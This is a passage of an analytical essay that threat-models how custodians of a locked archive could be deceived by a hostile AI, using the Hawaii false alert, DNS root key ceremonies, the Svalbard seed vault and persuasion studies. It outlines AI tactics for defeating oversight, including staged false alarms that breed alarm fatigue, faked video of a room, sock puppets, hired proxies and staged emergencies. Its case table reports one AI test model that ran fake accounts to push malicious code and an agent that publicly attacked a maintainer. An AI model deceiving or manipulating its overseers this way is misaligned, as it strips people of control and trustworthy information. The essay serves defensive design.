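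The agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert, so *k* was one, as it was for XZ Utils. A second officer would have prevented the alert if they had understood that it was a drill, but not if they had misheard the same message.

According to MPR News (2018), the agency told the governor, David Ige, at 8:09 that the alert was false, and posted a notice on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20. Ige did not share the notice until 8:24, a delay he attributed to not knowing his Twitter password. The formal correction did not go out through the system that had carried the alert until 8:45, which was 38 minutes after the false alert and 36 minutes after the agency had told Ige.

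NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes the FCC's final report, which blames the delay on the Hawaii agency's lack of safeguards and protocols for issuing a rapid correction. Residents also struggled to check the alert by phone because the emergency lines were congested and many calls did not connect. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that the slow correction had made the panic worse.

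An archive's planners might give each custodian a secret code for recognising genuine messages. The code would prove who had sent a warning, but not that the warning was true. The officer in Hawaii was authorised and, by the FCC's account, sincere. An attacker who deceived such an official would not need to steal the code, because the official would attach it to the false warning.

Corrections have the same difficulty. Custodians who received a coded order to open the archive and then a telephone call cancelling it would have good reason to suspect the call, because an attacker who wanted the archive to stay shut might well make such a call after a genuine order. The cancellation would need to be as hard to forge as the order and to arrive before anyone broke the seals. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, which might be too slow for an archive.

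### When false alarms lead to refusal

On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged that false alarms can erode public confidence in emergency notifications. Maui Now's *FCC*, a local news article, quotes the regulator's chairman, Ajit Pai, making the same point. These are officials' concerns, not measurements, but the problem is familiar and is known as alarm fatigue. People who have responded to many false alarms tend to respond to the next one more slowly or not at all.

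This can happen to careful people. Suppose the invented archive faces one real emergency in ten years, and an attacker stages a false one every month. The custodians would receive 120 false alarms and one true one. A custodian who ignored them all would be right more than 99% of the time, but would fail in the one emergency the archive exists for. The hoaxes can have this effect without fooling anybody, because each one the custodians expose is more evidence that alarms are nearly always false. The attacker chose that proportion by deciding how many false alarms to stage.

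Checking adds to the strain. Network Rail could manage one inspection at Lancaster, but if a picture of a different bridge arrived every night, its engineers would soon be exhausted or some bridges would go uninspected. Other organisations filter what reaches their staff, as the Philadelphia police did. A filter strict enough to stop every invented tip would probably also discard some from real witnesses who were afraid to give their names. If an archive's office filtered its messages in the same way, the custodians might never learn that a genuine request had arrived.

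Drills can also contribute to mistakes. The officer in Hawaii mistook an exercise for an attack, and custodians who had sat through dozens of exercises could make the opposite mistake and treat a real disaster as another drill. A note saying that the event was real would not help much, since Hawaii's false alert included one.

An AI trying to keep the archive shut could therefore spend months staging emergencies that it expected the custodians to recognize as false. It could also leave some of the false alarms to human pranksters. The five custodians would have gone through the same alarms and investigations, so they would probably lose patience at about the same time. Three refusals would keep the archive closed, and each custodian who refused could point to a long record of being right about earlier alarms.

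## The DNS root key and the Svalbard seed vault: how working custodians control release

In 2015 and 2020, emergencies tested two institutions that keep something valuable locked away for other people. One guards the cryptographic key at the top of the internet's naming system, and the other stores duplicate seeds for the world's crop collections. Nobody has reported an attack in either case, and AI played no part, but both show what custodians do when their normal arrangements become impossible.

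### What the root key protects

When someone types a web address, their computer asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the numerical address of the right machine. The root zone, at the top of the DNS hierarchy, lists the servers for endings such as .com and .no, and those servers point to the next level down. An attacker who forges one of these answers can send the visitor to a false site.

Digital signatures make forged DNS answers detectable. Each level signs the key of the level below, so software can check an answer by following the signatures up to the root. There is no level above the root to sign its key, so the computers that check answers, called resolvers, store the key's public half in advance. The secret half is the root key signing key, or root key for short.

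The root key signs only other keys. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, signs the zone with a working key, which the root key certifies as genuine. In *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (2020), Kim Davies explains that this makes the working key easy to change, whereas a new root key has to reach resolvers all over the world. Davies is president of Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which operates the root key for its parent, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names.

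Someone who secretly copied the root key could certify their own working keys and use them to sign forged answers. But even genuine signatures prove only that nobody has altered an answer in transit. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) states that they do not identify the legal entity behind a domain name, so a fraudulent site can have valid signatures.

### A key ceremony, step by step

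PTI uses the root key about four times a year, at scripted events called key ceremonies. The ceremonies normally alternate between guarded sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and each produces the signatures for one calendar quarter. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records that the ceremony on 12 August 2026 covered the last quarter of the year.

The key sits inside a hardware security module, a device that destroys its contents if anyone tries to open it. Each site has its own seven crypto officers, and one smart card belongs to each officer. The officers represent the internet's technical community and do not work for PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Turning the device on takes three of the seven cards, so in the notation of the invented archive, *n* is seven and *k* is three.

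No one can reach the key alone. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people at a signing: three crypto officers, an administrator who runs the ceremony, two internal witnesses, a controller for each of two safes, and a system administrator in case the equipment fails.

| Barrier | What is behind it | Who opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony room | The signing area and the safe room | An internal witness, with the administrator or system administrator |
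| Safe room | Both safes | The administrator and an internal witness together |
| Equipment safe | The hardware security module | A controller who knows the combination |
| Credentials safe | The officers' deposit boxes | A different controller |
| Deposit box | One officer's smart card, in a sealed bag | The officer's key and the administrator's guard key together |
| Hardware security module | The root key | Three officers' cards |

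Between ceremonies, the officers take their deposit-box keys home, but the cards stay in the safe. For each ceremony, staff bring the module and the cards into the room in tamper-evident bags. The officers' cards then go into the module one at a time. Every card has the same PIN, which PTI publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so the security depends on the cards, the safes and the people watching.

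The administrator next loads Verisign's request, a file containing the working keys that need certifying. To confirm that the file is genuine, a Verisign representative known to the participants can read out its fingerprint in person or over a loudspeaker phone. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, so if it matches that of the file in the room, nobody has swapped the file in transit. Alternatively, the signing computer can verify that the request follows on from Verisign's last one. The module then signs the keys, the administrator exports the result, and everything goes back into sealed bags and safes before anyone leaves.

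A script sets out each step of a ceremony. Ondřej Filip, one of the crypto officers, lists one in May 2022 that took 14 people six hours and one in April 2023 that took 19 people three and a half hours. PTI streams each ceremony, and outside witnesses follow along and can object. PTI later posts the video, script and software online.

Davies says ceremonies rarely follow the script exactly. When something goes wrong, the administrator consults an internal witness, decides what to do and records the departure as an "exception". This is sensible, because people who expected trouble over small departures would be tempted to hide them.

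### How unlikely is a conspiracy?

PTI designed these combinations of people so that the chance of finding a group willing to conspire is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The figure is easy to reproduce. A conspiracy needs an administrator, an internal witness, a controller for each safe and three officers. If a site has two people for each of the first four posts, the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplied together:

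0.0038 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 0.00000034

That is about one in three million. The officers' threshold alone would leave a chance of about one in 270, so most of the calculated protection comes from giving different people different locks. But the administrators and internal witnesses are less independent than the officers, because they are staff and the same manager might be able to pressure both groups. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one person's dishonesty doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

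The calculation also covers only dishonest people. PTI checks its trusted people's past employment, references and finances, and repeats these checks at least every five years. They would find nothing wrong with an honest officer who had believed a false report, and one report could mislead several officers at once.

This hardly matters in normal times, because the officers have little to be deceived about. Ceremonies take place every quarter, whatever is in the news, and the officers judge whether everyone has followed the procedure. The invented archive's release condition would require its five custodians to judge events in the outside world.

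### A jammed safe

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, PTI staff were about to upgrade a lock when one of the safes would not open. Davies (2020) recalls in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that it was unclear whether the lock had failed or the controller had entered the combination incorrectly, and that the officers would soon have to fly home. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. The ceremony took place four days late, the first delay in ten years according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

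A burglar with the same 20 hours could also have drilled the safe, but the ruined lock would have revealed the break-in. Davies explains that the system is mainly meant to prevent *undetected* access, because PTI can replace the key if it knows somebody has reached it. Discovering a break-in would help an archive's custodians less, because the intruder would still have any copies they had made.

### The ceremony of April 2020

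By March, the pandemic was threatening the next ceremony, due in Culpeper on 23 April. A signing needs three of the seven officers, so five absences are enough to stop it, and travel restrictions could keep that many away at once. PTI had scattered the officers around the world to make conspiracy harder, but Davies said the dispersal was "basically your worst enemy" in this kind of emergency.

According to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), without a new ceremony, checks on DNS signatures would have begun to fail in July, and people around the world would have had trouble reaching sites. Like the archive's custodians, PTI risked serious harm both by refusing to open and by opening improperly.

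PTI had built its sites so that staff could hold a ceremony without the minimum number of officers in a disaster. But Davies admits that nobody had properly defined what would trigger one, so PTI and ICANN had to settle that during the emergency. They drew up four options and said who could move from each to the next:

- **Hold the ceremony as planned.** Davies could abandon this option if he was not confident that it would work.
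- **Use only people based in the United States.** Three of Culpeper's seven officers lived there, which left no spare. ICANN's president could give this up if the ceremony could not take place by 8 May.
- **Use only staff in the Los Angeles area.** The officers would take part remotely. If this had not happened by 19 June, the decision passed to ICANN's board.
- **Stop signing the root zone.** Operators everywhere would have had to turn off their signature checks at short notice, and some would probably have missed the message.

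More drastic options needed more senior approval, and the dates kept anyone from postponing the decision until the signatures ran out.

In late March, Davies described the plans on public mailing lists. Sergey Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the officers' credentials in their absence "will shatter confidence" in the arrangement. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that he hoped confidence did not depend only on the officers, since anyone could watch and an outside firm audited the process. Myasoedov had a point, because an auditor who finds a problem afterwards cannot stop a ceremony as an officer with a key can. But delaying the ceremony for long would have broken the system the officers were protecting.

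PTI also consulted the officers, the auditor and Verisign. On 6 April a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives changed the written rules, and on 16 April every board member present voted for the plan. None of these bodies was independent of ICANN. The officers could have refused to send their keys, but PTI could then have drilled open their deposit boxes, as it had done before when two officers resigned.

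PTI used the Los Angeles option. Four officers, one more than the threshold, wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags. Each officer sent their key to a different staff member, so no one person held enough keys to reach the threshold. The Register quotes the organisers' promise that the bags would stay closed until the ceremony, where each officer could see that their key was in the same condition as when they sent it.

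According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, seven people were on site, all of whom worked for PTI or ICANN. The officers joined a private video call and could interrupt, and the auditor also watched remotely.

The group produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again in 2020. PTI had first proposed six months but extended the period after hearing from the officers. PTI now also had to guard the extra signatures, which it released one quarter's worth at a time. Pavez (2020), PTI's cryptographic key manager, announced on 16 November that the last set had gone to Verisign.

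### Why people could check the exceptions

The page for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) has footage from three cameras, the planned script, the script with notes from the day, and the computer logs, so outsiders can compare what PTI planned with what it did. The emergency itself was also unusually easy to verify, because every officer could see closed airports and empty streets without relying on PTI's word. The officers also had about four weeks to object between the first public proposal and the ceremony. Custodians who received a false report of water rising around their archive would have neither independent evidence of the emergency nor weeks to object.

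The changes considerably weakened one protection. An officer in the room can refuse to unlock a box, but in April 2020 the officers could only object over a video link to staff who already had the officers' keys. If the link had failed at the wrong moment, an objection might have come too late. That risk was reasonable during a pandemic, but it would be much worse if a hostile AI controlled part of the network, because the AI might cut the link or show absent custodians a false picture of the room.

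PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) now covers this kind of case. If the officers cannot attend, they should preferably send their keys, as they did in 2020. If there is no time for that, staff may drill the deposit boxes, provided that they film the work and sign statements about it. If nobody can get into either site, staff can create a temporary key elsewhere. The practice statement also limits emergency departures from normal procedure to what the signing needs, and management must consent to and document them.

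The three-of-seven rule therefore applies only in normal conditions, and PTI's staff can bypass it in an emergency if they leave a record. The invented archive would need a similar exception. An attacker could then try to trigger the weaker emergency rules by making the custodians unreachable, or by convincing the officials in charge that they were, instead of persuading three custodians to approve.

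### Svalbard's depositor rule

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is on the same Norwegian archipelago as GitHub's film. It stores duplicate seeds for genebanks, which preserve seeds and supply them to plant breeders and researchers. Norway owns the vault, and its agriculture ministry manages it with NordGen (the Nordic countries' genebank) and the Crop Trust (an international organisation that funds seed collections).

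Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* compares the vault's arrangement to a safety deposit box. Only the institution that deposited a box may withdraw and open it. Staff store the boxes without looking inside, under what the vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation* calls "black box conditions".

No committee therefore has to decide whether the world needs the seeds badly enough. If a genebank asks for its own boxes, the staff have to establish who is asking, which is usually much easier than judging an emergency. The rule also doesn't let Norway or another genebank claim somebody else's collection. This was probably important in persuading countries to send their seeds to a vault that another country owns.

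### What ICARDA took out and put back

By 2019, the only genebank that had withdrawn seeds from Svalbard was that of the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), which kept its main collection in Aleppo, Syria. According to ICARDA, it sent Svalbard 116,476 accessions (separately catalogued seed samples) between 2008 and 2014.

ICARDA describes the seeds in its Aleppo collection as safely stored, but because of the war its staff could no longer grow fresh seed from them or send samples to breeders. In 2015 ICARDA decided to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco and asked the vault for its duplicates. The vault returned all of them in three stages.

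| Withdrawal | Accessions | Boxes | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 38,073 | 128 | 57 boxes to Lebanon, 71 to Morocco |
| 2017 | 54,354 | 161 | Lebanon and Morocco |
| 2019 | 24,049 | 36 | 5 boxes to Lebanon, 31 to Morocco |

The box counts come from Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow* for 2015 and its *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* for 2017. For the second withdrawal, Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* gives 54,354 accessions, whereas ICARDA reported 52,451. The vault's figure is more likely to be right, because with it the three withdrawals add up to exactly 116,476.

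ICARDA sowed the first seeds in November 2015 and harvested many of the crops the next summer. *Seeds from Aleppo back in the Seed Vault* reports that it deposited fresh seed in Svalbard on 22 February 2017. Between 2017 and the last withdrawal in 2019, ICARDA deposited 42,729 accessions, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. That is more than a third of the number it had withdrawn, and most of the new seed came from plants grown from the withdrawn samples. ICARDA expected another 20,000 accessions to be ready soon.

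ICARDA reported that the seeds from the first two withdrawals had germinated, so it had evidence that storage had worked before it took out the last batch. The request was easy to believe because the war was public knowledge and the vault had been receiving ICARDA's boxes for years. HortiDaily's *Retrieval of seeds from Global Seed Vault to replace Aleppo gene bank* reports that an ICARDA curator travelled to Svalbard in 2017 to help identify the boxes.

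### A valid request from a deceived or captured depositor

The depositor rule is weaker if someone has taken control of the depositor. An armed group that occupied a genebank's offices could force the director to sign a request, or install its own director, and the signature and letterhead might still be genuine. If two people both claimed to run the genebank, the vault's managers would need more than the rule to decide which of them represented the depositor.

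Deception is harder to notice because it doesn't require replacing the director. False engineering reports could convince an honest director that the vault is about to flood, leading the director to ask for every box back. A telephone call to the director would expose a forged request like Dark Clark's letters to schools, but in this case the director would confirm the request. Even a curator who traveled to Svalbard and proved his identity would be acting on the same false reports.

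The rule limits the damage, since one deceived genebank can remove only its own boxes. The boxes also contain duplicates, so the genebank may still have the originals. Dividing a software archive among depositors in this way would be less effective, because one depositor's box might contain the compiler that everyone else needed, and an attacker would need only a copy to study it.

A deceived depositor could also put the wrong thing into storage. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021) requires deposited seeds to be important to food security "to the best of the Depositor's knowledge", and the staff do not open the boxes to check. A genebank can later plant a few seeds and see what grows, but a software archivist has no equally simple test for a hidden backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

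PTI depends on Verisign in a similar way. Reading out the fingerprint shows that the file in the room is the one Verisign sent. If an intruder had already replaced a working key inside Verisign, the representative could read the matching fingerprint in good faith, and the officers could certify the intruder's key while following every step correctly. The intruder would first have to defeat Verisign's own controls, and nobody who shares control of the root key may also share control of the working key. But the officers have no independent way to tell whether an intruder has defeated Verisign's controls.

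PTI's precautions are mainly against conspirators and burglars, and the vault's are against the loss of seed collections and disputes over who owns them. Neither institution was designed to resist an adversary who deceives honest, authorised people. Sealed bags, cameras and logs work well for detecting a break-in, but they might show nothing unusual after a deception, because the right people would have used the right keys and followed every step.

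## What a contact ban stops and what it lets through

Custodians could obey a contact ban faithfully and still be deceived, just as deceived officers could follow the script of a key ceremony. The ban's value therefore depends on how much influence an AI would lose if it could not talk to the custodians and had to work through other people and published text.

### How the cases compare

Nine recorded cases resemble parts of an attack on an archive, although the case of the Chinese ship involved no attack and the Philadelphia case probably didn't either.

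| Case | Route | Who reached the decision-maker | Decision sought | Duration | What stopped it | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Help and complaints on a mailing list | Accounts under invented names | Share control, then adopt a bad release | Two years and five months | A developer looked into slow logins | None known |
| Mythos 5 test | Malicious code with fake supporters | Accounts run by the AI | Accept the code | Part of one test | A student ran the code in isolation | Acted on its own initiative |
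| Matplotlib | Public attack on a maintainer | An agent that did not pose as human | Accept its code | About a day | A written policy and firm colleagues | Wrote the attack and probably chose it |
| Bogus Bylines | Articles under invented names | A think tank and editors acting in good faith | Publish the articles | About 15 months | OpenAI banned the accounts | Tool for editing and pitching |
| Dark Clark | A research centre and forged letters | Unwitting staff and a false official address | Hold school events, among others | Unclear | OpenAI banned the accounts | Tool, mostly for internal reports |
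| RentAHuman | Small paid jobs | Clients whom workers could not identify | Accept a job | A snapshot of one day | Few places were filled | Often unclear |
| Carlisle Bridge | False picture after a real earthquake | Social media users | None known; trains stopped | An hour and a half | Engineers inspected the bridge | Probably a tool for making the picture |
| Philadelphia tip | Public form | The model itself | None known | 72 days until discovery | Police records marked it as spam | Wrote and sent it unasked |
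| Chinese ship | Official intelligence report | An analyst who trusted a chatbot | None intended; a boarding nearly followed | Unclear | Officials asked how the report was made | Misidentified the cargo |

A ban on knowing contact would clearly have applied to only one of the nine decision-makers. MJ Rathbun did not hide that it was an agent, so Shambaugh could have refused to deal with it for that reason alone. The student in the Mythos 5 case and the Florida editor thought they were dealing with people. In the ship case, a ban that covered the analyst would have prevented the false report, but if it had covered only the officials who could order the boarding, they would still have read that report in the same standard format.

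It is impossible to tell from these cases how often a ban would help, because a ban that worked would probably leave no incident to record. But they do show that an attacker can avoid a ban with little effort. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that the agent spent only one or two hours of its 59-hour run on the article about him, and an agent capable of that could presumably have signed the article with a human name.

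### Why live conversation is worth banning

The best direct evidence for a ban comes from experiments that compared talking to an AI with reading a message written by one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. Some only read a 200-word message from one of the models instead of having a conversation. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than its message did, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

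That is a substantial advantage to take away from an attacker. But by the same figures, the message alone had 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect. The conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so part of the difference may come from the extra material rather than the exchange. A custodian who read a long report by an AI might be less protected than the comparison suggests.

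Conversation looks more dangerous in later experiments with newer models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had a record of persuading others, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the researchers' 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were was higher than the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

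Custodians who are used to lobbyists would therefore face stronger persuasion from an AI. A ban at least ends the conversation, whereas a warning that they were talking to a machine might not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Google DeepMind's research is a further argument for banning contact rather than training custodians to spot manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which also favoured one side. In half of these conversations,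 the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive.

On public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards on three of four measures, including willingness to sign a petition. In finance, they changed more people's investment choices and persuaded more people to stake a bonus on the result. But on health, the model with only a hidden goal was *less* likely than the cards to strengthen an opinion people already leaned towards.

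In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to, but it was usually about as successful either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, though they may not have caused it. A custodian who had learned to recognise threats and appeals to guilt could still give way to a calm, one-sided argument.

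These results are hard to apply to a decision about an archive, partly because no participant was responsible for anything like one. The investment task, a choice between a safe fund and a risky one, is perhaps the closest, but success in one subject did not predict success in another. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. In DeepMind's announcement of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

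A contact ban stops the AI from persuading custodians directly and from learning how they respond to its arguments. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, this model chose from at least 12 possible replies, which made the open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. Under a ban, the AI can still collect a custodian's age, politics and past statements, but it cannot adapt its next argument to the custodian's objections.

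A contact ban also stops custodians from revealing useful information to an AI in conversation. A custodian who explains to an AI why she is not yet convinced has told it what evidence to forge. She may also reveal which colleagues are wavering, or how long the custodians can hold out without a fuel delivery. The ban is simple enough to follow when tired or frightened, because nobody has to judge whether an argument is sound before ending the conversation. If an AI does approach openly, the custodians can report the approach itself.

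### A sender nobody can identify

An AI has to write like a person to get past the ban unrecognised, and the 2026 experiments give some idea of what it loses by doing so.

The unrestricted AI answered in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version limited to about the debaters' message length and speed, roughly 50 words after a minute and a half. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller, and it tied with elite debaters who had practised against the unrestricted AI. Participants also rated it as more human-like. An AI that wrote this way to hide its identity would therefore lose its advantage over the best human persuaders, but it would still persuade about as well as they do and could write to all five custodians at once.

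PeaceVoice, the think tank that passed along the Ervin Hoskins column, has since tightened its AI policy, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*. A stricter policy may discourage honest contributors from using a chatbot, but it would have caught Hoskins only if someone had first worked out that it applied to his column. The custodians' ban has the same problem, and stricter penalties would not solve it, because the custodians are not choosing to break the rule.

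### The people who inform the custodian

The ban also does not cover the engineers, briefing officers and relatives who inform a custodian and may use AI themselves. Passing a message through one of them probably weakens it. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation and the slowed version about 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. An engineer repeating a consultant's warning over lunch will remember only a few of its claims, though a written briefing has no such limit. Participants also could not tell when they were hearing falsehoods, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt the other side had lied to them.

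But the engineer has the custodian's trust, which the AI lacks. The persuaders in those experiments were all strangers to the people they were persuading, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. Nobody seems to have measured whether trust makes up for the lost detail, but it might well do so in an archive with a few long-serving custodians.

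The DeepMind studies do not settle the matter, because Akbulut and colleagues tested only a model talking to one person. They did not assess AI as a tool for producing material for other kinds of campaign, which is how the Iranian and Russian operators used it. One incidental result was that the cards did unusually well in the health studies. The researchers think this may be because they presented those cards as reviews from focus groups. In the other studies, the cards summarised analysts' views or search results. If they are right, plain text that seems to come from ordinary people can have much of the same effect as a conversation, and no contact ban would keep it from a custodian.

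The contact ban doesn't cover the public either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got people to act on opinions they already held. An attacker could use the same method to gather signatures for a petition asking the five custodians to open the archive. Every signature could be genuine, so a search for sock puppets would find none.

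Reaching enough people would be harder than in the experiment, where participants were paid to take part in the conversation. The same experiments also slightly weaken the case for the ban, because the models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In 2025, conversation was better than a written message at changing opinions, but that advantage may not carry over to an act such as approving a release.

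Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debating experiments again, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So a single conversation long before someone became a custodian is probably not much of a threat. But an attacker who can fake an emergency and demand an answer the same evening does not need the effect to last.

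### Ten reports, or one report ten times

Suppose a custodian who has followed the ban hears from ten people that ordinary backups have failed across the region. How much this should change her mind depends mainly on how many of the ten learned it separately.

In this invented example, the chance of a true emergency is 1 in 1,000 before any reports arrive, and each report is five times as likely to arrive if the emergency is true as if it is not. The odds of an emergency start at 1 to 999, and each independent report multiplies them by five, so after *m* reports they are 5ᵐ to 999. One report gives 5 to 999, a chance of about 0.5%. Ten independent reports give 9,765,625 to 999, which is near certainty.

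If all ten people are repeating one report, the custodian has only the evidence of one report, and the chance is still about 0.5%.

| Separate origins behind the ten reports | Chance that the emergency is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 99.99% |

A custodian who treats ten copies of one report as ten independent reports will be almost certain of a claim that has a 1 in 200 chance of being true. None of the ten sources has to lie for this to happen. A repeated report deserves some extra weight if the person repeating it checked it first, but the Star's editor had not checked Hoskins's column.

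*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, shows why it is hard to count the people behind a set of messages. The paper concerns computer networks that protect data by spreading copies among many members. If one member can pose as a hundred, the copies may all end up on one machine, which would defeat the protection. A network can test its members by having them all solve a puzzle at the same moment, but a machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can take them one after another under as many names as it likes. Asking members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem, because false identities can vouch for each other. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

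Whoever ran the accounts on the XZ mailing list faced an easier test than Douceur's, because email addresses are much cheaper than the computing power his test requires. A hostile AI that controlled many machines could pass Douceur's test too. Custodians could insist on meeting people in person, because nobody can be in two rooms at once, but RentAHuman shows that an attacker can hire people to attend.

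Even someone who knows that two reports overlap may not correct for the overlap. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). They paid participants for accurate estimates of an unknown number. Four computers each produced a clue. Participants saw the first computer's clue, then three averages that each combined it with one of the other clues, so the first clue was part of everything they saw.

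If the first clue was 12 and the others were all 0, for instance, participants would see 12, 6, 6 and 6. The average of these figures is 7.5, but the average of the four original clues is 3. Participants knew how the averages had been made and could have worked out the original clues, but many treated the four figures as if they were independent. Others corrected for the overlap almost completely. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and their estimates improved considerably when the experimenters drew attention to the shared clue.

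This is fairly encouraging for custodians, since it suggests they can learn to ask where each report started. But the participants knew exactly how their sources overlapped. A custodian may have ten honest informants who do not know that they all rely on one invented expert.

### Why more custodians may not help

How much protection threshold approval gives depends on the same distinction, between separate errors and a shared one.

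Suppose that a false report misleads each of the five custodians with a chance of 0.1, independently of the others. A wrongful release takes at least three mistakes:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The chance is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the chance that one custodian acting alone would be misled.

Now add a common cause. Let there be a 5% chance that a convincing false story reaches all five, and let it mislead each of them with a chance of 0.8. When that happens, at least three will believe it about 94% of the time. The total chance of a wrongful release is then

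0.05 × 0.942 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5%, more than six times as high. Most of it comes from the shared story, although the story is absent 95% of the time.

Appointing more custodians seems an obvious remedy, so the next table compares two larger thresholds with the original. The last column gives the chance of a wrongful refusal in a true emergency, assuming each custodian independently refuses by mistake one time in ten. All inputs are again invented.

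| Approvals needed | Wrongful release, separate errors only | Wrongful release, with the shared story | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.6% | 41% |

Moving to a rule that five of nine custodians must agree cuts the risk from separate errors by about nine-tenths but hardly changes the total risk. If each custodian is more likely than not to believe the false story, adding custodians makes a mistaken majority more likely when the story arrives. With five custodians, requiring all of them to agree does reduce the risk of wrongful release, because one sceptic can stop it, but it would also keep the archive shut in about two out of five true emergencies.

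The same model gives a rough estimate of what a contact ban might add. Suppose the ban prevents private conversations with the AI and so halves the chance that a custodian is misled separately, from 0.1 to 0.05. With three of five custodians needed, the total risk falls from 5.5% to 4.8%. The ban might also make the shared story less convincing, since the AI could no longer answer each custodian's doubts. If this also lowered each custodian's chance of being misled by the story from 0.8 to 0.6, the total would be 3.5%. That is a worthwhile improvement for a rule that takes little effort, but most of the remaining risk would still come from the shared story. Halving the chance that such a story reaches the custodians, without any ban, would bring the total down to 3.2%.

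The ranking depends on the inputs. If false stories that reached everyone were very rare, both the ban and extra custodians would look better. Nobody has the data to say how rare such stories would be, particularly when an adversary is trying to create one.

### When a staged emergency looks the same as a true one

The first calculation assumed that each report was five times as likely in a true emergency. That may be reasonable when false reports come from mistakes and pranks. An adversary can remove the difference by staging an emergency with the same reports that a true one would produce.

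Suppose the chance of a true emergency is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a staged one is 1 in 100, and both produce identical reports. Once the reports arrive, the emergency is ten times as likely to be staged as true, so the chance that it is true is about 9%. A hundred more reports would leave it at 9%, even if they came from a hundred different eyewitnesses, as long as the adversary could arrange what they saw. More intelligent custodians would do no better, because nothing in the reports would distinguish the two situations.

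However many messages the custodians receive, they can tell a true emergency from a staged one only through an observation that the adversary cannot shape. If the odds were ten to one against a true emergency, and the custodians observed something 100 times as likely in a true emergency as in a staged one, the odds would become ten to one in favour, a chance of about 91%.

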